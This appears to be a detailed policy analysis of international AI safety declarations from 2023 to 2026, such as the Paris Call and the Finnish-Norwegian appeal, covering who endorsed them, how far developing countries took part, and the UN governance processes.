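All three demands are requests. The leaders who signed head governments in the second and third groups, so they are partly asking themselves to act, but they set no date and promise no law or money. This makes the appeal easier to sign than its language suggests. None of the strongest American or Chinese developers had its headquarters in a country whose leader signed.

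#### The 22 supporters

The Norwegian government counted 22 supporting leaders at launch, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), describes them as 22 leaders from 20 countries. This is slightly wrong because one of the 22 is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The other 21 are national leaders from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc reported 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had joined or someone had counted Finland twice.

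Five of the 20 signatories were developing countries by the World Bank's income bands of July 2025: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. That is about the same share as in the Hiroshima Friends Group in October 2025. India, Brazil and China did not sign at launch, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 members that did. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

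Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, and the leaders of only eight of the 27 member states signed with her, so her signature is not an endorsement by the EU. At the AI summits, by contrast, the Commission endorsed texts for the Union after asking the member states. Other governments can still see from her signature that the Commission supports testing before release and is open to a new international body, a year after Washington rejected much milder language.

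#### The language on access

The leaders wrote that tighter control of AI must not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The second demand also covers access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" in all regions. Several developing countries raised the same worry at the UN that week.

At Bletchley, governments had treated development as a separate cause to support alongside safety work. Here the leaders treat unequal access as a possible side effect of safety measures themselves. If governments restrict dangerous models to countries they trust, as in the trusted-partner plan, poor countries with weak ties to the United States are the most likely to lose access. The leaders also ask for access to evaluation, which would let a country such as Kenya check a model's safety itself instead of relying on the developer's word.

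It is unclear whether Kenya, South Africa or another developing country asked for this language. Støre and Stubb may have included it from the start to attract such countries. The leaders offered no funding for it, a weakness shared by the development passages of every earlier summit text.

Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said that a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The appeal was her own president's initiative, so she is hardly a neutral judge of its effect.

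### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, in person or by video. The declaration they agreed covers the misuse of AI in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that escape human control. The Paris AI summit statement of February 2025 had almost nothing on frontier risk.

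#### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI and Domyn) and four civil society organisations. All of the six governments except France had already backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

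Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of signatories. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation. The Canadian page had described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the three governments probably joined overnight, although the Dutch page dates all the signatures 9 November. The longer list includes four of the G7's seven members.

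Sierra Leone was the only developing country. Supporters of the September appeal had included five developing countries, Germany and the European Commission, and none of them was on either list.

The wording also varies slightly between copies. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgent in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French and Dutch copies, including Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification". The Canadian page seems to have gone online about an hour before the French one, so the word was most likely a late addition that Ottawa missed. The addition matters because verification implies that somebody will check what companies report.

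#### Outside testing and shutdown

The most demanding sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. It does not specify which country's authorities, so it would require little of an American company that follows US standards. The US executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

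The developers' promise on testing is weaker still. The September appeal had asked for testing before every deployment, but the developers say they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could sign this without changing its practices.

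The wording on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to install mechanisms that can stop a model they control, "including during training and internal use". This covers unreleased models, which earlier texts mostly neglected and which matter more now that the leading companies run stronger models internally than they sell. But the developers did not say when they would use the mechanisms. In the Seoul commitments, companies had at least promised to define a level of risk at which they would stop.

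Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also acknowledge that users can strip out the safeguards, but they promise no particular remedy. The text calls this removal "abliteration", a term from the open-model community. Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs all publish such models, which may be why the text then protects the benefits of open development.

#### Incident alerts and liability

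Governments, researchers and developers commit to information sharing and early warning systems, and call rapid alerts "essential". The details are much weaker, as they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing ways to report serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". An alert system would be useful to countries with no frontier developers, which otherwise learn of dangerous failures from the news, but the signatories do not promise to warn countries outside the group.

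Two passages on governments' own duties go beyond earlier texts. Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but they do not yet commit to passing such laws. Such laws could matter a great deal to developing countries, whose citizens use models made elsewhere and would struggle to claim compensation from an American company.

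The Paris Call sets no deadlines for its promises and no common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. The fairest defence of the Call is that companies signed it. No developers signed the September appeal, which asked more of them.

#### Who stayed out

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, nor did India, which had co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit. Among the companies, Google's absence is the most damaging because it is one of the three leading American developers and had signed at both Seoul and New Delhi.

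The signatories said they were building on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting and the September appeal. They left out the New Delhi declaration and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two recent processes in which developing countries had the largest part. They hope that test results will become more accessible "to countries across different regions", but never mention developing countries.

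Macron attracted more signatories on a different subject the following day, when dozens of countries at the same forum signed a declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The number of signatures on the Paris Call therefore had more to do with its subject, or with how France gathered supporters, than with a general reluctance to sign French texts.

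### Do strong wording, American participation and broad support trade off?

| | G7 leaders' texts, 2025 and 2026 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI subject | Adoption (2025), child safety (2026) | Control of frontier models | Safety and security of frontier models |
| Firmest language | Safety by design for children | Mandatory testing, and perhaps a new institution | Shutdown mechanisms, and compliance with national standards |
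| Form | Promises by governments | Requests | Promises by governments and companies |
| American government | Took part | Did not sign | Attended but did not sign |
| Countries at launch | 7 and the EU | 20, and the Commission's president | 6, rising to 9 |
| Developing countries | None | 5 | None, rising to 1 |

Since 2025, the United States has joined the G7 texts and the New Delhi declaration, which ask little of frontier developers, and stayed out of the two texts that ask more. But this reflects the policy of one administration. In 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm. Even the current administration has shifted a little, since it now treats some models as too dangerous to share and sent a cabinet member to the Paris meeting.

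There is much less evidence of a trade-off between strength and breadth. The September appeal is in most respects stronger than the Paris Call, yet it attracted more than three times as many countries at launch, including all the developing countries that signed either text. This is probably because the appeal is a request to companies and requires nothing of governments, while the Paris Call at least implies laws on liability and whistleblower protection. The appeal's language on access may also have helped it win support from Kenya and South Africa. Neither explanation is certain, because there are only two texts to compare and no list of who was invited to sign.

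The Paris Call also shows that European governments can reach American developers without going through the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, as they had at Seoul. This route is limited because those companies are subject first to American law, and in June the US government had shown that it could take a model off the market within a day. The companies can also choose among competing texts, so OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, cite whichever voluntary promise on outside testing suited them best.

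The United States has meanwhile gathered support for its own wording. Eight days after the Evian summit, it hosted a meeting of Pax Silica, its alliance on chips and critical minerals, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. That is more countries than either European text attracted at launch. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the same meeting. European governments evidently see no contradiction between asking for stricter control of frontier models and joining an American alliance that may help them obtain chips.

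The G7 is unlikely to return to the Hiroshima approach soon, because under its usual rotation the United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda. Other members are turning to other forums. At the UN in September, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promoted the Hiroshima process and said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The G20 works by consensus, so he would need the United States and China to agree, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

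## Which states were left out, and at what stage?

Of the UN's 193 member states, 96 have endorsed none of the texts from the four AI summits, according to the lists that governments published. The most populous of these are Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam. At Bletchley, most of the missing states were probably not invited. At the later summits in Paris and New Delhi, many countries took part without endorsing a text.

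### Absences before the signing

Four governments have hosted a summit and so controlled its agenda. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only developing country among them. Switzerland will host the next summit.

Hosts have also chosen which countries to invite. Velasco and colleagues describe three alternatives: setting criteria for membership, combining a core group with guests, or opening the meeting to every country. The UK government published the list of countries endorsing the Bletchley declaration under the heading "The countries represented were", so every government that attended endorsed it. The other 165 UN members neither attended nor endorsed the declaration. A few may have turned down an invitation, but a meeting of 28 countries was clearly not meant to include everyone.

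States left out of drafting are much harder to count. The 27 EU member states saw drafts of the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts, but no comparable public record exists for any African or Latin American government. India must have sent its draft to many of these African and Latin American governments, since they endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but nobody outside the negotiation can tell when, or whether they had time to propose changes.

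TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group that attended the Paris summit, wrote in its blog post *AI Action Summit* that Latin America was "largely absent". Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica came but had little effect on the agenda. TEDIC also reports criticism that the drafters did not consult civil society or academics beforehand.

Many countries took part in the two later summits without endorsing the resulting statements. Participants came to Paris from more than 100 countries, and 58 countries endorsed the statement. About 118 countries took part at New Delhi, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so about 28 had still not endorsed the declaration after the later signatures.

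These gaps don't show how many governments refused to sign. The Paris figure covers companies and researchers as well as governments, so a country could be among the 100 only because one of its researchers attended. Some governments may also just be slow to sign, since three countries joined the New Delhi declaration in the three days after 21 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

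### The endorsers as a share of states

The table uses the lists published by the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. It leaves out the EU and other organisations, New Zealand's late signature of the Bletchley text, and the Vatican, which endorsed the Paris statement but is not a UN member. The population shares use the UN's 2025 estimates.

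| Text | UN members (of 193) | African states (of 54) | Latin American and Caribbean states (of 33) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 (15%) | 3 (6%) | 2 (6%) | 60% |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 (14%) | 3 (6%) | 2 (6%) | 42% |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 (30%) | 7 (13%) | 4 (12%) | 59% |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 (47%) | 12 (22%) | 13 (39%) | 75% |

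The 28 countries that endorsed Bletchley are 14.5 per cent of the 193 UN members, and the three African endorsers (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are 5.6 per cent of Africa's 54 states. The Latin American figure for Paris could be too low, because TEDIC names eight further signatories from the region, including Argentina, Colombia and Peru, that are not on the Canadian list.

The number of states signing in their own names doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but most of the added states were EU members. Six EU members endorsed the Bletchley Declaration individually, while the other 21 backed it only through the EU's signature. At Paris all 27 signed individually. Because the member states had approved the EU's endorsement each time, it is reasonable to count all of them throughout. On that basis, there were 49 states at Bletchley, 49 at the Seoul ministers' meeting, 57 at Paris and 90 at New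 Delhi, where most of the growth occurred.

Six UN members that had endorsed the Paris statement are not on India's list of endorsers for the New Delhi summit: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. Nigeria had also endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul ministers' texts. New Delhi was the first of the summits hosted by a developing country, and it got many more African signatures than any earlier one, but not those of Nigeria, Africa's most populous state, or South Africa, one of its largest economies.

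### The endorsers as a share of population

The 28 countries at Bletchley had about 4.96 billion people, or 60 per cent of the 2025 world population of about 8.23 billion. The equivalent totals were 0.87 billion for the Seoul leaders' text, 4.85 billion for Paris and 6.15 billion for New Delhi.

The two measures differ so much because of India and China, which are 1 per cent of the UN's members but have 35 per cent of the world's people. Without them, the share of the world's people represented at Bletchley falls from 60 to 25 per cent. Roughly half of UN members have fewer than ten million inhabitants, so a summit can leave out many states without leaving out many people.

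This also explains why Paris, with twice as many states as Bletchley, had a slightly smaller share of the population. The United States, the Philippines, Türkiye and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Paris one, and most of the newcomers were small European countries.

The pattern is similar within Africa. The three African states at Bletchley had about 20 per cent of the continent's people, most of them in Nigeria, which alone has 15 per cent. The twelve that signed at New Delhi had 32 per cent. If Nigeria and South Africa had also signed, the share would have been about half.

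Counting people and counting states serve different purposes. A host can fairly use population to show that most of humanity lives under governments that accept a text. But India's signature gives a small island state no say, and only a count of states will show that the island state was missing.

### How many were developing countries?

*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an article by the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, puts 75 per cent of the New Delhi signatories in the Global South and 35 per cent in the Global North. These figures add up to 110 per cent.

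Under the World Bank's July 2025 income bands, 41 of the 90 countries on India's final list (46 per cent) are developing and 49 are high-income. A looser regional definition, which counts Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Fiji, and all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, raises the total only to 46 countries, or 51 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is therefore much too high on either definition, and the figure for the Global North is too low.

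By the same income bands, 10 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text were developing countries (36 per cent), as were 18 of the 57 UN members that endorsed the Paris text (32 per cent). There were none among the Seoul leaders. The poorest states have been almost entirely missing. Rwanda was the only low-income country to endorse the Bletchley and Paris texts, and the only other countries in that group that clearly joined it at New Delhi were Gambia and Mozambique.

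### Other counts, and what they measure

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts appointed by the secretary-general, examined which countries belonged to seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Its final report, published in September 2024, found that 118 of the 193 UN member states belonged to none of the initiatives and seven states belonged to all of them. Most of the 118 were in the Global South.

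The panel's count of 118 states that took part in none of the initiatives is useful, but its count of seven that took part in all of them is not. One initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, which only the G7's members could join, so the count could not have exceeded seven. The panel also combined different stages of negotiation. Most of its initiatives were texts that governments had endorsed, but one was the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, so a state that helped to draft the convention but never signed it counted as taking part. The panel's figure of 118 is higher than the 96 states that have endorsed no summit text, mainly because the panel finished its work before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

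The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 compared 40 countries and found that six had signed all five of the texts it treated as key. The result of such an all-or-nothing test depends heavily on which texts are chosen. For example, eight states endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul leaders', Paris and New Delhi texts, and none of them is a developing country. If the Seoul leaders' text is replaced with the one ministers agreed a day later, the number rises to 18, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine. The index also leaves out more than 150 states, including most of those with the least access to these negotiations.

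*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reviews conventions, principles and summits one at a time and records which countries took part in each, without calculating a single score. It defines the "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. Participation varied widely by forum. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is addressed to its 194 member states, whereas only nine Global Majority countries in the review belonged to the OECD or had adopted its AI principles as non-members.

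Okolo and Raji distinguish between the stages at which states take part. They argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in starting these efforts, not a marginal role or a chance to sign afterwards. By that standard, a rising number of endorsers would not be enough to make the process inclusive.

### Three cases of partial participation

#### Latin America and the Council of Europe's convention

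The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft it, according to Okolo and Raji. By July 2025, ten months after the Council opened the convention for signature, sixteen countries had signed, but none of these five had.

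The five countries could have signed despite being outside Europe. Non-members may sign, and eight non-European countries had signed the Council's older convention on data protection. The AI convention's legal force is a more likely obstacle, since four of the five have endorsed non-binding summit texts: Mexico at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, Uruguay at Paris, and Costa Rica and Peru at New Delhi. Argentina endorsed none of these texts.

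Ten months is also a short time for a government to decide on a treaty, so a missing signature in July 2025 was not necessarily a refusal. These five would be missing from a count of signatures, but they helped write the treaty, while most developing countries had no part in writing the summit texts.

#### Kenya and the AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. Kenya was not among them, although its minister endorsed the broader statement the next day.

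According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), the United States promoted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country.

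Kenya had no part in the leaders' statement that proposed the network, but it got a seat in the network. For a government that wants to learn how to test frontier models, a seat is probably more useful than signing the statement would have been, because members work together on testing and evaluation. Nigeria and Rwanda, which had endorsed the same summit texts as Kenya up to that point, did not get a seat. Germany and Italy had signed the leaders' statement but took part in the network only through the EU.

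#### Pakistan and Taiwan

Neither Pakistan nor Taiwan is on the New Delhi list, and India did not publish reasons. Taiwan's absence is almost certainly due to its political status. It is not a UN member, India does not recognise it as a state, and China, which claims it, endorsed the declaration. Taiwan is not on the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris lists either. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and had its own draft AI law, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason. Calculations based on the UN's 193 members do not count Taiwan as absent.

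Pakistan has about 255 million people, more than any other country that has endorsed none of the texts. Its government was not ignoring AI, since it had a national AI strategy or plan by the time Okolo and Raji wrote. Pakistan's absence from the New Delhi list may well be due to its relations with India, with which it had fought a short conflict in May 2025, but this is a guess, and it leaves open whether India failed to invite Pakistan or Pakistan refused to sign. It also cannot explain why Pakistan is missing from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris lists.

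### Not invited, not able or not willing?

Most of the states absent from Bletchley and the Seoul leaders' session had not been invited, so their absence was not a refusal to sign. Ten leaders signed at Seoul, but we can't infer from this what the other 183 UN members would have accepted.

The only absentees well documented as unwilling are two of the richest, the United States and the United Kingdom at Paris. Nigeria and South Africa had shown that they could approve a summit text, so inability is a weak explanation for their absence from India's list. They may have objected to something in the declaration, failed to finish their approvals, or not thought it worth the effort.

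Lack of staff or money is the hardest cause to establish, because governments seldom say that they cannot keep up with a negotiation. Okolo and Raji describe conditions that would make such a shortage likely. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and many AI specialists leave for better-paid jobs abroad. In Oceania, where no developing country had a separate AI governance framework, governments were concentrating on basic digital services.

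Their list of African AI policies allows a rough test of whether capacity matters. By July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy, which suggests that somebody in government was working on the subject. Seven of the 13 (54 per cent) have endorsed at least one summit text: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal. Only eight of the other 41 African states (20 per cent) have done so. One would expect this gap if capacity mattered, but a strategy is also a sign of interest, and hosts may prefer to invite governments that already have one. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of capacity, interest and invitations.

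The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is also good evidence that lack of capacity does not stop African governments from signing. It came out of a summit that Rwanda hosted in Kigali in April 2025, two months after seven African states endorsed the Paris statement. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration. Most of those governments had not endorsed any earlier AI summit text, but they could evidently approve an AI declaration when an African host asked them to and the subject was Africa's own development. Staff shortages may still matter a good deal at the drafting stage, because negotiating the details of a frontier safety text takes more specialists than signing a regional declaration.

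## What have developing countries asked for, and where have they been heard?

Developing countries broadly agree that they want a say in the rules for AI and help building their own capacity, but they agree much less about what the rules should contain. In September 2026 Türkiye's president asked the UN for a convention on AI, and a day later Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Developing countries have had most success at the UN, where they have helped to lead negotiations and now have seats in a new forum on AI governance. China is offering them a second route through its own organisation. In both places they have had more influence over who takes part and what help poorer countries should get than over commitments on frontier risk.

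### What governments asked for in September 2026

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that three world leaders raised concerns about AI in their annual UN General Assembly speeches in 2017 and 135 did so in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The table draws on the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

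| Country | Speaker | Request or position |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Javier Milei, president | No pre-emptive regulation, and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents |
| Bangladesh | Tarique Rahman, prime minister | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| Barbados | Mia Mottley, prime minister | Rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" |
| DR Congo | Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister | A fund for building capacity, and support for the UN's dialogue on AI |
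| India | S. Jaishankar, foreign minister | The right of each country to develop its own models and decide how to use them |
| Nigeria | Kashim Shettima, vice-president | Attention to AI's benefits, and no surrender to "paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Ishaq Dar, foreign minister | Caution about frontier AI, without "a new form of gatekeeping" |
| South Africa | Ronald Lamola, foreign minister | An African stake in shaping the rules |
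| Türkiye | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, president | A UN convention on AI |

The World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country. But it belongs to the Group of 77, and many poorer states share its complaint, since Barbados has endorsed none of the summit texts.

Few of these positions are about frontier risk. Pakistan's is the most direct. At a Security Council meeting on AI, Dar took seriously the calls to "pace" frontier AI, or slow its development so that safety work can keep up, but warned that a slowdown could let a few countries or companies control access to the technology. The American government had provided an example of such control three months earlier, when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

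Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, was probably objecting to the balance of the international debate rather than to any regulation of AI. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but he wanted its uses in health care, education and farming to get as much attention. Nigeria's legislators have been considering controls of their own. Okolo and Raji report that a consolidated package of four AI bills passed its second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. One of the bills provides for risk assessment and penalties.

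### Where the demands conflict

The clearest conflict is over who should pay when AI does damage. Milei wants to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents. At a summit in Bridgetown in November, Mottley was asked whether a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. The two leaders' interests differ because Argentina is offering tax incentives to attract AI companies, while Barbados mostly expects to buy from them.

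Türkiye and India would also find it hard to draft a convention together. A convention strict enough to matter would limit what governments let their companies build, but Jaishankar wants each country to decide this according to its own goals. They could agree on a weak convention, but it would add little to the existing voluntary texts.

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have bargaining power that most developing countries lack. Both linked AI to their mineral resources, and Suminwa mentioned cobalt specifically. The United States wants such minerals for its Pax Silica alliance, so it has a reason to listen to both countries. But they are more likely to get investment or computing power in exchange for minerals than a change to a paragraph on model testing.

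All nine governments could probably sign a text about training and investment, because they would give up nothing by doing so. But a text on testing, liability or limits for frontier models would divide them. This is one reason developing countries find it easier to ask for a role in drafting than to present a draft of their own.

### What African governments wrote for themselves

African governments have produced two joint texts on AI that show which subjects they choose when nobody else sets the agenda. The African Union's executive council endorsed a continental AI strategy in Ghana in July 2024. According to Okolo and Raji, dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it, and it sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

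- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies;
- system-level risks, such as bias, discrimination and poor data protection;
- structural risks, including unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

None of the four groups is about loss of control or help with making weapons, the main concerns at Bletchley. Okolo and Raji attribute the first group to Africa's experience of pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, often caused by foreign companies. The strategy is non-binding, like the summit texts, but Okolo and Raji think it could lead to a binding regional agreement.

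The Africa Declaration followed in Kigali in April 2025. Its signatories want to create a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists, and an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work. The declaration doesn't oblige anyone to pay into the fund, but it does set a target, while the summit texts included no figure.

Outside Africa, the two texts have had little effect on how governments write about frontier AI. The Paris summit statement listed the African Union's strategy among existing efforts but adopted none of its risk categories as such. The statement does include the concern about misinformation, but European governments had already been worried about that for years.

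### The UN route

#### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI governance, adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. In this resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, governments encouraged one another to identify and test for risks before systems go into use, and to help developing countries close the digital divide. China led the second, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, adopted on 1 July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, which would be unlikely now.

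Neither the American nor the Chinese resolution is binding. Developing countries, like all UN members, could propose changes to both, but the drafting records are not public. The American resolution has more on testing, and the Chinese one has more on capacity. So as far as the published texts show, the UN's wording on risk in 2024 came mainly from a negotiation led by a G7 government.

Leaders at Seoul took up that wording in May 2024. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they credited the American resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". Every UN member had accepted the resolution, so the ten governments at Seoul could cite it as evidence of wide support, even though they were writing their own text without the other members.

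#### The Global Digital Compact and its two bodies

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations. The countries that lead a UN negotiation usually collect other members' proposals and revise the draft, much as a summit host does. This role gave Zambia more control over the wording than any African government had at the AI summits.

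Governments agreed in the Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on how both would work. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both bodies cover only non-military AI.

The South Centre regards carrying out the Compact as the most viable way to put developing countries' priorities into AI governance. It says less about frontier risk. The UN texts it recommends mostly set up procedures, and a country can lead the drafting of a procedure without changing anyone's commitments on dangerous models.

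The UN selected the scientific panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States voted against them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel.

The panel's first report, in July 2026, covered frontier risk as well as development. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The panel's chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise its evidence. The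 panel may therefore influence how governments describe the risks, but it will not draft their commitments.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also proposed a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. He wants every country to have what his report called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". Suminwa backed such a fund in her September speech. Contributions would be voluntary, and the fund would be a twentieth of the size African governments named in Kigali.

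#### What the consultation found

Before the first meeting of the global dialogue, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first, according to the UN announcement carried by IT-Online, a South African news site.

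The result is limited evidence that developing countries are choosing development over safety, because the announcement does not separate rich governments from poor ones, or give the number of governments that replied or the margin between the two subjects. A government that ranks capacity first may still want strict testing. Safety also requires some kinds of capacity, since a country without trained staff or computing power cannot test a model itself. Gill made this point with World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are more than three times as many high-income economies as low-income ones, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

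The split among the groups suggests that campaigners and researchers don't necessarily speak for governments, even where both complain of exclusion. The UN announcement also called the wish to continue the process an "area of consensus", because more than 500 submissions asked for it. That is only about a third of the total, though the other respondents may not have objected.

Rich countries' institutions also took part in the consultation. In its submission, the OECD (2026) recommended, among other things, its reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code.

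#### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN members. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among them, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Far more countries took part than at any AI summit.

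Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure must be too high if endorsing a summit text counts as taking part. According to the published lists, 97 UN members had endorsed at least one such text. At most about 30 members can have missed Geneva, so at least 67 of the 97 were there. That leaves at most about 96 newcomers, which would still be more than half of the delegations.

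One of the agenda's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the United Nations combined it with the "interoperability" of governance, meaning how well different countries' rules work together. The opening speakers in the combined session talked mainly about interoperability. The facilitator compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ from country to country but work with an adapter.

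Costa Rica co-chaired the session and made the most specific proposal in its opening part. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's representative wanted five things in place before the next dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and tests in many languages. Under the proposal, poorer countries could introduce these at their own speed.

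She also explained why a country without computing power has little influence over safety standards. The countries and companies with the most computing power run most of the tests, so they largely decide which risks to measure, which benchmarks to trust and which languages to cover. Governments then write standards from that evidence. On this view, a country that joins only at the drafting stage is too late, because others have already chosen what counts as a risk. Costa Rica, like Barbados, is a high-income country that belongs to the Group of 77, but the argument applies more strongly to poorer states.

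Her figure of 118 countries not meaningfully engaged in the main discussions of AI governance was out of date. It matches the UN advisory body's count from before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

Japan used the same session to promote the Hiroshima code. Its representative, Yoichi Iida, reported that a comparison of the G7's framework with the South-East Asian guidelines had found some gaps but many more points in common. He attributed many of the gaps to social and cultural differences. The overlap is encouraging for companies that must follow both, but it is not evidence that the G7 would amend the code where the two differ.

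#### What the co-chairs reported

The dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, which is easier to publish than a negotiated text because no government has to endorse it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

1. AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
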